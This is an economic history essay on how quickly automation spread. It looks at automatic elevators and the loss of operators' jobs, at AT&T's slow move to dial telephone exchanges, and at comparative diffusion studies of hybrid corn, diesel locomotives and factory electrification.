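The borough totals are reliable as printed. With Brooklyn and Richmond (now Staten Island) included, they add up to 25,927 passenger and 15,722 freight elevators, which together match the article's citywide figure of 41,649. The count of automatic elevators in Queens is less certain because the scanned text reads "SOO", which is most likely 800. If it is 500, the share falls to 53%.

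The Manhattan figure is harder to accept. It would make more than half of the borough's passenger elevators automatic, but according to the same sentence, Manhattan depended primarily on operators. The 11,000 may be a misprint, or it may include freight elevators, in which case 35% of all Manhattan's elevators were automatic. Both statements may also be true, because a few crowded office elevators can carry more people than many quiet ones in apartment houses. The Manhattan share cannot be determined without the original records.

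Bernstein attributed the difference between the boroughs to their buildings, and he expected Manhattan, with its skyscrapers, to rely on operators for years to come.

The comparison is useful because the three boroughs shared a city government and a pool of elevator suppliers, and many people who lived in the Bronx or Queens worked in Manhattan. Some of them must have used automatic elevators at home and ridden with an operator at the office. Ignorance of the technology or a general fear of it would have slowed adoption in all three boroughs. The pattern fits much better with the threshold account of diffusion, in which a machine becomes worthwhile for some buyers earlier than for others.

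Some of these elevators never replaced an operator. Smith (2024) points out in *Elevators* that early elevators were too expensive for apartment buildings of just a few storeys, particularly when they needed a full-time operator. Push-button control helped create a market for elevators in such buildings. A high share of automatic elevators in Queens therefore partly reflects elevators that nobody would have installed if each had needed an operator.

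The 1936 article also shows how long old equipment could survive. Nearly a thousand hydraulic elevators were still running in downtown Manhattan, although electric ones had replaced them in new work. The borough also had a few steam-driven elevators, which Bernstein expected to last as long as their buildings.

In 1936, New York had a quarter of all American elevators, which implies a national total of about 167,000. Smith puts today's total at more than 1.03 million, about six times as many, though the two counts may not cover the same types of equipment. Even if owners had never scrapped or converted any of the 1936 elevators, those elevators would be only about a sixth of today's total.

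### Why new buildings switched first

Automatic control added very little to the cost of elevators in a new office building. Otis's system for the Washington National Insurance Company in Evanston, Illinois, cost only 2½% more to install than regular operator-run cars, according to Time's *Goods & Services* column. Otis presented it as the first system to make push-button elevators practical in busy office buildings, but Nichols, an Otis engineer, says the 1950 Dallas installation was the first.

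The best available figure for savings is Otis's own projection of $7,000 a year in labour costs for each car. This figure and the 2½% extra cost of an automatic elevator may both have come from the seller, so they deserve some suspicion, but the conclusion holds even if either is far off. A new automatic elevator would have taken a year or more to pay back its extra cost only if the operator-run version cost at least $280,000, since 2½% of that is $7,000. If Otis had overstated the saving by a factor of two, the price would still have had to be at least $140,000.

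The calculation was different for existing buildings. In November 1963 the Empire State Building's managers planned to install 58 automatic elevators for $2 million, according to a news story reproduced by Realtime1960s. That is about $34,500 each. At a saving of $7,000 a year, each elevator would pay for itself in 4.9 years, or in about six years if the owner paid 6% interest on the money.

The managers' own estimate was similar to Otis's projection. They expected to recover the cost within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which required saving at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,900 per elevator and $6,150 per operator. The similarity is reassuring, but the managers could have based their estimate on a manufacturer's figures, so the two may not be independent.

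No source gives the price of an operator-run elevator to compare with these figures. If it was also $34,500, a new automatic elevator would have cost about $860 more and made up the difference in six or seven weeks. The payback period for the conversion would then have been forty times as long.

The gap was so wide because ordinary new office elevators already had most of the automatic equipment by 1950, while many older buildings had none. A new elevator needed little beyond better doors and group control to run without an operator. Owners of those older buildings had to buy decades of improvements at once and take elevators out of service during the work, while tenants still needed to reach their offices.

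The small premium also helps explain why the change in new buildings was so quick. A machine that pays for itself in weeks is worthwhile for nearly everyone who is about to buy, so adoption depends mainly on whether buyers trust it to work.

Otis also used savings on staff to sell elevators for small buildings. One of its advertisements in Hong Kong promised apartment owners that lower operating expenses would "pay for the lifts in a few years". This is a much stronger claim than saying the savings would cover the extra cost of automatic control, because it includes the cost of the whole elevator. It depends on comparing the new elevator with one that had attendants around the clock, and an owner who had planned to build without an elevator would have saved nothing.

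### Conversions

Many owners converted even though the payback period was much longer. In 1956, only six years after the first operatorless office installation, Otis did about $20 million of work converting manual elevators to automatic. That was equal to about a sixth of its total 1955 sales of $121 million.

Otis's total is in dollars, so the number of elevators it converted has to be estimated. At the Empire State Building's price, $20 million would pay for 580 conversions. That estimate is probably too low, because few buildings had shafts as tall or cars as fast. At a third of the price, the same money would pay for about 1,740. If owners dismissed as many operators per converted elevator as the Empire State Building planned to, between 650 and 1,950 people would have lost their jobs to Otis's conversions that year.

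The Empire State Building was slow to convert. Its managers planned to begin work in December 1963 and finish by the end of 1965, when the building would be 34 years old. A project that pays for itself in five years is normally attractive, and at the savings the managers expected, each year of delay cost the building at least $400,000. If the costs and savings had been the same in 1956, the building could have converted then and recovered its money before the actual work began.

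Wages were probably lower in 1956, which would have made the earlier project less profitable. The age of the machinery may also have mattered. If the original equipment was near the end of its life, some of the $2 million went on replacements that the building would soon have needed anyway, so the extra cost of removing the operators was less than $34,500 per elevator and the payback period was shorter than five years. An owner with newer equipment would have had to count the full cost.

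The plan was also for only partial automation. The building had 74 elevators and 100 operators. Converting 58 elevators and dismissing 65 operators would leave 35 operators for the other 16 elevators, or more than two for each. Some of those 16 may have run for longer hours, or some operators may have stayed on in the automatic elevators. Either way, the number of operators is an imperfect guide to the number of manual elevators.

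### Operators' jobs

The U.S. Census Bureau counted elevator operators every ten years. The right-hand column below shows these counts divided by the number of people in the labour force.

| Year | Elevator operators | Per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 | 45 |
| 1910 | 25,000 | 67 |
| 1920 | 41,000 | 97 |
| 1930 | 68,000 | 140 |
| 1940 | 87,000 | 168 |
| 1950 | 97,000 | 164 |
| 1960 | 77,000 | 113 |
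| 1970 | 37,000 | 46 |

Changes in the way the bureau classified occupations make little difference here. On the 1960 definitions, the 1950 figure is 94,000.

The number of operators more than doubled between 1920 and 1950, while engineers automated levelling, stopping and the opening of doors. These improvements made operators' work easier, but each car still needed its own operator. In another of its Hong Kong advertisements, the Otis Elevator Company still recommended full-time attendants for busy buildings, even when the cars stopped automatically. The attendants' remaining duties were to prevent overcrowding and make sure that people got on and off promptly.

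Automating most of the job therefore saved the owner very little in wages per car, although faster service could reduce the number of cars a building needed. Nearly all the saving came when the last few tasks were automated. The share of an operator's tasks that machines could do rose steadily from the 1920s onward, while the number of operators continued to rise.

The number of elevator operators fell by only 18% between 1950 and 1960 on the 1960 definitions, or about 2% a year. In the 1960s it fell by 52%, or about 7% a year. Nearly all the change in new office elevators took place between 1950 and 1960, so buyers had largely finished switching to automatic ones before most of the job losses occurred.

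Slow replacement of old equipment accounts for much of this delay. Operators who stayed in new automatic cars until tenants grew used to them would have added to it. The faster decline in the 1960s has at least two possible causes. Owners may have converted more of their working elevators as wages rose and the new systems proved themselves. Many old elevators may also have been due for replacement, since the number of operators had grown by 27,000 in the 1920s and elevators installed in that decade were thirty to fifty years old in the 1960s. The census figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

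New York's decline seems to have been faster. In the 1963 news story, Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, said the city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 thirteen years later. That is a fall of 71%, or nearly 10% a year.

His figures are hard to reconcile with the national ones. They imply that New York had 37% of the country's operators in 1950, though it had only about a quarter of the country's elevators in 1936. If the national decline was steady through the 1960s, about 59,000 operators remained nationwide in late 1963, and New York alone accounted for roughly 70% of all the jobs lost since 1950. This is possible in a city with so many towers, but the union may also have counted relief workers and others whom the census classified elsewhere, or Shortman may have chosen round numbers to make a point. The size of the change is therefore much less certain than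 its direction.

### The only occupation lost to automation

Elevator operators have become a standard example in debates about technology and work because of a count in the economist James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Many had disappeared, but he attributed only the loss of the elevator operator largely to automation.

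Press reports usually give the total as 270, as does the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 other occupations disappeared because demand for them fell and five because their technology became obsolete. That leaves 232 of the 270, or 86%, still existing in some form.

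Bessen traced each 1950 occupation through later census classifications. The census combines occupations when they become too small, so he examined every case in which one had been renamed or absorbed into a broader group and judged the reason. He attributed the decline of boardinghouse keepers to falling demand and that of telegraph operators to obsolescence. One could reasonably count telegraph operators as lost to automation in a broader sense, since other machines took over carrying messages. But counting all five obsolete occupations as automated would bring the total to only six.

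The count is a poor measure of how many jobs machines have replaced. An occupation that loses nine tenths of its workers is not counted as eliminated if enough remain for it to be listed. There were still 37,000 elevator operators in 1970, so a similar count ending that year might have shown no occupations eliminated by automation.

Bessen's main point is the difference between automating part of a job and automating all of it. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, expresses this in a simple model. The number of workers *L* equals the quantity that customers demand, *D*, divided by output per worker, *A*:

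L = D / A

If competition makes firms pass the savings on to customers, a 1% rise in output per worker lowers the price by about 1%. Demand then rises by about ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, and employment changes by about (ε − 1)%. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A 1% gain in productivity therefore raised employment by about 1.1% in 1810 and reduced it by almost 1% in 1995.

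The model does not apply once a machine needs no worker at all. Before 1950, elevator operation was more like weaving, in that employment grew along with the number of elevators even as machines took over parts of the operator's job. After 1950, machines could do the rest of the job. Americans now have far more elevators than in 1950, but extra rides in automatic elevators create no work for operators.

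A few operators remain, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still has a classification manual entry for the occupation, *K454 Elevator Operators*. Some operators run old manual elevators that owners have chosen to preserve. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* shows one, a 1926 Otis car in the Young-Quinlan building in Minneapolis. In 2017 more than fifty buildings in New York, most of them apartment houses, still had operators. They earned about $24 an hour, according to Design Observer. At that rate, staffing one elevator day and night costs about $210,000 a year in wages, so residents who keep the service must value it for reasons other than transport.

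Attendants also work in some elevators that can run without them. At five deep subway stations in northern Manhattan, elevators are the main way to reach the platforms. New York's transit agency automated these elevators in the 1970s but kept the operators. In the early 2000s it cut their number to one per station, which saved $1.2 million a year. It tried to remove the rest in 2007 but gave up after residents and elected officials objected. It tried again in 2018 and gave up after the transport workers' union objected.

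## Telephone exchanges: evidence from company records and city changeovers

Thousands of separate owners decided when to automate America's elevators, and few recorded their reasons. Most American telephones, by contrast, belonged to the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose archives hold the memos in which engineers compared switchboard operators with machines. AT&T provided local service through regional subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System. It made its own equipment, had access to capital and knew about automatic switching almost from the start, but it did not finish replacing operators on local calls until 1978.

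### What the operator did

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), describes how a manual exchange worked. When a caller was waiting, an "A" operator saw a light on the switchboard. She asked for the number and sometimes connected the call herself, but she usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit. At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had trouble. Other operators handled long-distance calls or looked up numbers.

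In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that connected calls without an operator. In the version that became standard, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange. These pulses moved a series of selectors to the right line. The switch replaced operators only on local calls, and people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

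### Ninety years to the last manual exchange

Strowger received his patent in 1891, and a company formed to exploit it sold exchanges to the "independents", the telephone companies outside the Bell System. Thousands of independents had formed after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, but only a handful bought automatic equipment. AT&T began its own experiments in 1902, and two years later its engineers studied the independents' automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two Massachusetts towns. In its early trials, AT&T found no material saving over manual service. It did not begin advising its subsidiaries to automate until 1917, and then only in large cities with several exchanges.

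| Date | Stage | Bell telephones on dial service |
|---|---|---|
| November 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia | close to none |
| 1930 | | 32% |
| 1940 | | 60% |
| June 1978 | last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island, California | 100% |

A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures has a growth rate b of 0.116 and takes 38 years to rise from 10% to 90%. But that curve passes 10% in mid-1917, more than two years before the Norfolk installation, so it can't be right for the early years. Actual adoption rose faster in the 1920s and then slowed. Few subsidiaries planned changeovers after the Depression began, and wartime limits on copper later stopped new installations.

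Even as a rough figure, 38 years is far longer than the four to nine years that new office elevators seem to have taken. But the two figures measure different things, because the telephone percentages cover all equipment in service, not just new installations. The share of new installations is not a useful measure for telephones, because a new subscriber got whatever kind of telephone the local exchange could handle. AT&T chose the equipment for a whole exchange at a time, and since most of those exchanges were already working, the typical changeover was a retrofit.

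### Why AT&T waited

Feigenbaum and Gross divide the ninety years into two delays with different causes. The first lasted thirty years, from Strowger's invention to the changeover in Norfolk. It was due partly to the shortcomings of early machines and partly to the quality of manual service, which an internal AT&T history from 1937 described as fast, accurate and dependable in exchanges of practically every size. Automatic equipment did not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s.

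The other part of the problem was that AT&T had built its whole business around operators, so replacing them meant changing many other things:

- **Numbering.** In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial had only digits. AT&T's solution was to print letters beside them, so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name.
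- **Billing and prices.** The operator who timed calls and wrote tickets was no longer on the line. Costs also shifted from wages to equipment, and AT&T could not change its prices without approval from regulators.
- **Equipment.** Subscribers needed new telephones and directories. Exchanges needed rewiring and sometimes a new building. Since neighbouring exchanges might remain manual for years, AT&T also had to develop switchboards that could pass calls between the two systems.
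- **Staffing.** An exchange had to hire people to maintain the machines, while keeping enough operators to run the old switchboard until its last day.

The public had to learn to dial, too. Telephone companies gave demonstrations and advertised in newspapers, on the radio and before films. Some customers resented doing work that an operator used to do. Preparing an exchange for the changeover generally took two to three years. Workers then cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes.

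The growth of its telephone network finally pushed AT&T to automate. *N* telephones have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In a large city, calls had to pass through more operators, and each operator had more exchange names and switchboard positions to learn. AT&T also worried about finding enough operators. It hired mainly young, white, American-born women, and as many as 40% of its operators left each year. According to a 1930 memo, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

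### Large cities first

The second delay, from 1919 to 1978, needs a different explanation, because AT&T already knew how to automate an exchange. To study it, Feigenbaum and Gross worked out when each city changed over, since AT&T kept no complete list. They searched digitised newspapers, reviewing more than 26,000 pages, and added an AT&T list of 164 larger cities. They found 688 cities and towns with a changeover by April 1940 and matched as many as they could to census records.

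| City's rank by size in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Smaller | 7% |

In their regression, a city with twice the population was about nine percentage points more likely to have changed over by 1940 (0.134 × ln 2), compared with an average of 11% for all cities. Among cities that changed over, one with twice the population did so about fifteen months earlier. The share of young women in work, a rough indicator of how hard it was to recruit operators, made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with AT&T's complaints about a labour shortage, although a better measure, such as local wages, might have given a different result.

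Any fixed cost favours large sites, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that size mattered even more for telephones. If the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible connections, it grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and so does the saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper. A city with ten times as many subscribers as a town would then save about a hundred times as much. As machines improved, automation would become worthwhile in smaller and smaller places, but it would take a very long time to reach the smallest. In 1940 more than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas.

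The squared relationship is probably too strong, because operators handled actual calls and a subscriber in a big city does not ring everyone in it. Across the industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones. This national average could hide rising costs in the largest cities, but it does not suggest that labour needs were growing uncontrollably. The pattern by city size is much better established than this explanation for it.

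### The integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that is involved in many of a firm's other activities. They use a simple model to show how such a task can delay automation even when the machine itself saves labour.

A hypothetical telephone company handles billing, directory help and emergency calls. Each activity involves two tasks, one of its own and switching, which all three share. An activity costs 1 before any savings. Automating either task saves α/2. The activity also costs β less if both tasks are manual or both are automatic, because people and machines then don't have to work around each other. The company's cost per unit of service is the sum of the three activities' costs, multiplied by three to represent the complexity of running them together.

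Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.15. If every task is manual, each activity costs 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and a unit of service costs 3 × 3 × 0.85 = 7.65. If the company automates only switching, it saves 0.10 on each activity but loses the 0.15 benefit of matching methods. Each activity now costs 0.90, and the unit cost rises to 8.10. If it automates all four tasks, each activity costs 1 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the unit cost falls to 5.85.

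Whether the company should automate everything depends on the size of its market. Suppose it sells *M* − *P* units at a price *P*, where *M* is the market size, and each automated task requires an investment of 5. At the most profitable price, it earns (*M* − *c*)²/4 before paying for machines, where *c* is the unit cost.

| Choice | Unit cost | Investment | Profit if *M* = 20 | Profit if *M* = 40 |
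|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing automatic | 7.65 | 0 | 38.1 | 261.6 |
| Switching only | 8.10 | 5 | 30.4 | 249.4 |
| All four tasks | 5.85 | 20 | 30.1 | 271.6 |

The company in the small market should stay manual, and the one in the large market should automate everything at once. Whenever β is greater than α/2, neither should automate switching alone, even if the machine were free. Automating the three separate tasks but not switching is even worse, because it leads to the same unit cost as automating switching alone but takes three times the investment.

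A better machine can also make automation worthwhile for the small company. If α doubles to 0.4, full automation lowers its unit cost to 4.05 and raises its profit to 43.6. In the model, companies therefore wait a long time and then automate many tasks together, first in large markets and later in small ones.

The result depends heavily on β, which Feigenbaum and Gross assume rather than measure. Their evidence that other work changed comes from the census. After a changeover, the number of women operators in a city's telephone industry fell by about 36% (0.44 in logarithms), while the numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose. We would expect this if switching was tied to the rest of the business, but it would also happen if β were small, because any complicated machine needs mechanics. The model also oversimplifies by treating automation as an all-or-nothing choice.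 Dial exchanges worked alongside manual ones for decades, and operators kept connecting long-distance calls after local calls had become automatic.

### Did monopoly slow AT&T down?

A simpler explanation is that AT&T had little reason to hurry, a possibility raised in a post about the two economists' work on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Some independent companies had automatic exchanges long before AT&T did, which seems to support this explanation.

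The timing is evidence against the idea that competition pushed AT&T to automate. AT&T faced its stiffest competition in the years when it installed no automatic exchanges of its own. Its share of American telephones was 56% in 1902, 51% in 1907 and 58% in 1912. By 1932, when it was automating on a large scale, its share had reached 79%. Competition did not push most of the independents to automate either.

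The few that did automate had reasons that applied less to AT&T. Some ran small rural exchanges with too few calls to pay for operators day and night. One switchboard open all week needs 168 hours of staffing, or about four people working 42 hours each, even if hardly anyone rings after midnight. Another post on Conversable Economist, summarising an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives a technical reason why small companies led. Like manual switchboards, automatic exchanges of the period became more expensive per customer as a network grew, a problem not fully solved until digital switching arrived in the 1960s. If so, AT&T's case for automating big cities depended on manual costs rising faster than automatic ones.

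The independents automated in cities as well as villages. The 29 cities known to have had an automatic exchange before 1920 had an average adult population of about 39,000 in 1910, compared with 117,000 for the cities that followed in 1921–25. The equipment could therefore serve a fair-sized city before AT&T was willing to use it. Many independents were also new companies building their first exchange, with no manual system to replace. Because they differed from AT&T both in facing a dominant rival and in having less existing infrastructure to replace, their record does not show how much each difference contributed to their earlier automation.

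Regulation might even have encouraged AT&T to automate. Regulators limited its profit to a percentage of its capital. If the limit was 7%, spending $1 million on an automatic exchange would raise the permitted profit by $70,000 a year, while spending it on wages would add nothing. If AT&T could raise the money at 5%, it would gain $20,000 a year even if its total costs stayed the same. Newspapers of the time often reported that telephone companies were asking for higher rates to pay for dial equipment.

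Feigenbaum and Gross also point out that other countries took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so they also faced little competition. The comparison therefore shows only that AT&T was not unusually slow for a monopoly.

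Monopoly is therefore a poor explanation for the delay before 1919. It is more plausible for the decades afterwards, when a small town with a manual exchange rarely had another company to turn to.

### Operators and the women who came after them

The gradual changeover left some cities manual while similar ones went automatic, so researchers can compare them to measure what happened to workers. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 cities that changed over by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not, before and after each changeover. It is limited to cities of up to 100,000 people, because these usually changed over all at once, and it allows for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

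Individual operators were hard to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their surname when they married. The researchers used family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had already linked many women's records. They were able to follow more than 27,000 operators and compare most of them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

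An operator whose city changed over was about eight percentage points less likely to be a telephone company operator at the next census, a reduction of roughly a third. The effect was modest partly because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway. Those aged 26 or older, for whom the job was more often a career, were affected more and were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Women of all ages who kept working ended up in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of operators in other cities.

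Younger women lost an entry-level job that had been among the most common open to them. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a changeover, but the share of women of that age in work barely moved, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points. More of them became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new work for the women telephone companies no longer hired.

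The employment result is uncertain. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66% of all the young women in the comparison, and the margin of error on the employment estimate runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. Complete recovery is the best estimate, but the data can't quite rule out no recovery at all. The wage result is even less certain, because a change of 10% in either direction could have gone undetected. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after a changeover.

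Nationally, the number of operators rose at first despite automation, because the telephone network was growing so quickly. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when nearly a third of Bell telephones were already on dial service. The number fell to 153,000 by 1940.

### One owner, many decisions

AT&T's headquarters could recommend automatic switching, but managers at about two dozen regional companies decided when each exchange would get it. Three Massachusetts cities had access to the same equipment and the same advice from headquarters, but changed over years apart. Lawrence changed over in December 1924. Worcester, a somewhat larger city, followed in June 1930. Lowell, a manufacturing town similar to Lawrence and ten miles from it, waited until March 1939.

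The dates when individual cities changed over suggest that managers acted promptly once automation paid at a particular exchange, rather than spending decades coming round to the idea. City size predicts those dates better than anything else that Feigenbaum and Gross tested. The national percentages can't separate the two explanations, because they would look much the same under either. In 1917 AT&T advised automating the large cities and leaving the small ones manual, so a manual exchange in a small town in 1925 followed company policy and was no sign of ignorance or reluctance.

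Richer cities and those where operators had formed a union were also more likely to have dial service by 1940, but all the characteristics in the study, including size, together account for only about a quarter of the variation between cities. They do not explain why Lowell got dial service fourteen years after Lawrence.

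## Comparisons across many technologies

Elevators and telephone exchanges are only two cases, and either could be unusual. Several economists have measured how fast many technologies spread, using a common method, to find out what speed is normal and why some spread faster than others.

### Yearly figures from American industry

Jerome (1934) recorded mechanization in trades from steel to cigars, mostly between 1911 and 1931, in *Machine Sales and Other Measures of Mechanization, by Years*, an appendix to *Mechanization in Industry*. It is one of the oldest collections and still among the most useful, because it gives figures for nearly every year. Some columns are flows and others are stocks, and readers often need the footnotes to tell which.

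Ironworks cast pig iron in beds of sand until machines with moving moulds took over. Excluding iron that went to the steelworks still molten, machines cast none of it in 1890, 40% in 1904, 63% in 1920 and 91% in 1930. Although these are shares of each year's output, they behave like an installed-base share weighted by use, because the iron came from all the equipment then at work, old and new. The number of casting machines installed each year, which is a flow, was 13 in 1915 and only 2 in the slump of 1921.

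The column for electric motors in rolling mills also counts new installations each year, not the total in use. Mills installed 27,700 horsepower of electric main drives in 1912 and 243,975 in 1925, almost nine times as much. But Jerome gives no figure for new steam drives, so we can't calculate what share of new drives were electric.

For printing presses, Jerome gives the machine-fed share of cumulative sales since 1913. It rose from 9% in 1913 to 65% in 1920 and was still only 67% in 1928. This cumulative figure hides larger swings in yearly sales. It rose from 54% to 65% during 1920, so more than 65% of that year's sales must have been machine-fed. In 1922 it fell from 65% to 63%, so the share of that year's sales must have been below 63%.

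Counts of machines can be even more misleading. Coal miners used cutting machines to undercut the seam before bringing the coal down. The number of these machines in American bituminous (soft coal) mines fell from 21,229 in 1923 to 14,731 in 1929, while the share of coal they cut rose from 67% to 75%.

Two of Jerome's series show faster change. Automatic machines made half of American jars and bottles in 1917 and 90% by 1924–25. Machine-made cigars rose from less than 0.1% of output in 1917 to 11% in 1924 and 47% in 1930. A logistic curve through the last two cigar figures rises from 10% to 90% in about 13 years. But the series ends at 47%, so it doesn't show whether machines went on to make nearly all cigars or only half.

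### Hybrid corn and the three parts of a curve

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in American states and smaller crop districts. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the open-pollinated corn they replaced. Farmers choose their seed every spring, so no old equipment stays in service, and hybrids' share of new plantings is also their share of the whole crop.

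A fitted curve summarizes each district's adoption of hybrid corn by a starting date, a slope and a ceiling. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes the starting date to seed companies' profits, and the slope and ceiling to farmers' profits.

Griliches dated the start of adoption in each district to the year when hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached it in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia not until after 1948. For much of that gap, southern farmers had no good hybrids to plant, because breeders had to develop separate ones for each locality and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. The order in which districts reached 10% closely matched the order in which hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn there (a rank correlation of 0.93). Seed companies generally went first to districts with the most corn,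 where they could sell the most seed.

Hybrid corn spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. A 20% improvement adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields fifty, but only four on land that yields twenty. Farms with more acres of corn gained more in total. Acceptance was fastest around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. On Griliches's scale, a rate of 1.0 means hybrids went from 12% to 88% of acreage in four years, and a rate of 0.5 means they took eight. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 years at the first rate and 8.8 at the second.

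The ceiling on adoption of hybrid corn was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt by 1959. In the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota it was only 30 to 60%, because yields there were so low and variable that hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Someone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have wrongly concluded that these farmers were slow to adopt hybrids.

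Sociologists had studied the same change and emphasised farmers' education, status and personality. Griliches found that an index of living standards did not help to explain the differences between states, but conceded that areas with poor corn usually had poor farmers too. The western fringe helps separate the two explanations because farmers there were not especially poor and still adopted slowly. This supports the profit explanation, although it is only one region.

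Profit did not fully explain the spread of hybrid corn either. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids the first time, even though the seed required no new machinery. Farmers doubted the seed and tested it on a few acres. A large advantage shows up sooner in such a trial, so higher profit may have sped adoption partly by making it easier for farmers to see that the seed was better. Griliches later had reservations about describing adoption with a curve that depends only on time.

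### Mansfield's equation

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Mansfield measured how quickly firms adopted twelve innovations in four industries: bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (2005), on average half the firms in an industry had begun using an important innovation within five to ten years, though many innovations took longer.

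Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, gives a simple version of the equation that relates speed to profit and cost:

1/g = a + 0.121p − 0.006s

Here *g* is the 10-to-90 time in years for the share of major firms that use the innovation at all. Profitability, *p*, is the payback period firms required of their investments divided by the innovation's payback period. The initial investment, *s*, is a percentage of the average firm's assets. The constant *a* is −0.134 for railroads, −0.130 for coal, −0.118 for steel and −0.066 for brewing.

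Suppose railroads require a payback period of three years, and a new device pays for itself in two and costs 0.5% of a railroad's assets. Then *p* is 1.5, and 1/g is −0.134 + 0.1815 − 0.003 = 0.0445, so the 10-to-90 time is about 22 years. If the device pays for itself in eighteen months, *p* is 2 and the time drops to 9.5 years. Cutting the device's payback period by six months shortens diffusion by about thirteen years. Doubling the investment to 1% of assets, with *p* still at 1.5, adds less than two years.

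In brewing, the device with a two-year payback period would take only nine years. Mansfield thought the railroads' slowness might reflect conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway labour, but the equation can't separate these causes because its constant includes every difference between industries except *p* and *s*.

The equation fits the data almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Mansfield used only twelve innovations to estimate six numbers (four constants and two slopes). Metcalfe raises the deeper problem that profitability changes while an innovation spreads. Manufacturers improve the machine as they sell more of it, and makers of the older equipment improve theirs in response. The link between profitability and speed may therefore exist partly because speed affects profitability.

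Two of the railroad innovations resemble elevator automation. Centralised traffic control lets a dispatcher at one panel set the signals and switches along a long stretch of line. Car retarders, which are brakes built into the track of a sorting yard, slow freight cars as they roll downhill. Centralised control took about 25 years to reach all the major railroads and car retarders about 30, while diesel locomotives took about 15. These times run until the last major railroad adopted the innovation, so they are longer than the 10-to-90 times.

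They also count a railroad as soon as it starts using the device anywhere. To measure intensity of use, Mansfield tracked diesels' share of the locomotive fleets at thirty railroads. That share took nine years on average to rise from 10% to 90%, but six railroads needed only three or four years, and three others needed fourteen or more. Railroads that started later converted faster, perhaps because they could learn from the others' experience.

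Nine years is fast for such durable equipment. If railroads had bought diesels only to replace steam locomotives that had reached a fixed retirement age, that age would have been just eleven years. Steam locomotives lasted much longer than that, so the railroads must have scrapped many that still worked, as the owners of some office buildings did with their elevators.

Mansfield found only a weak tendency for early adopters of one innovation to adopt the next one early, and the tendency was even weaker when the innovations arrived many years apart.

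### Electric power in factories

Electric power spread through factories differently, slowly at first and then steadily for decades. Commercial electricity dates from 1882, but it supplied only about 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900. By 1930 it supplied 80%, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*.

The slow start fits David's account, in which owners had to redesign their factories first. A steam engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. An owner who replaced the engine with one large motor kept the shaft, the belts and the old layout. Giving each machine its own motor brought much more of the benefit. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one while the rest kept running.

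A logistic curve through the 1900 and 1930 figures for electric motors has a 10-to-90 time of about 32 years if the ceiling is 90%, where motors eventually levelled off, and 37 years if it is 100%. Motors spread quickly in this period compared with the two decades before it, but slowly compared with corn or diesels.

The share of horsepower also leaves out much of what David describes. One hundred-horsepower motor driving the old shaft counts the same as fifty two-horsepower motors, although only the small motors let the owner change the layout. Factories could therefore score high on this measure before doing most of their reorganisation.

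### The times side by side

The table compares these technologies with the elevator and the telephone exchange. Where the records do not cover the full rise from 10% to 90%, the table gives the part they cover.

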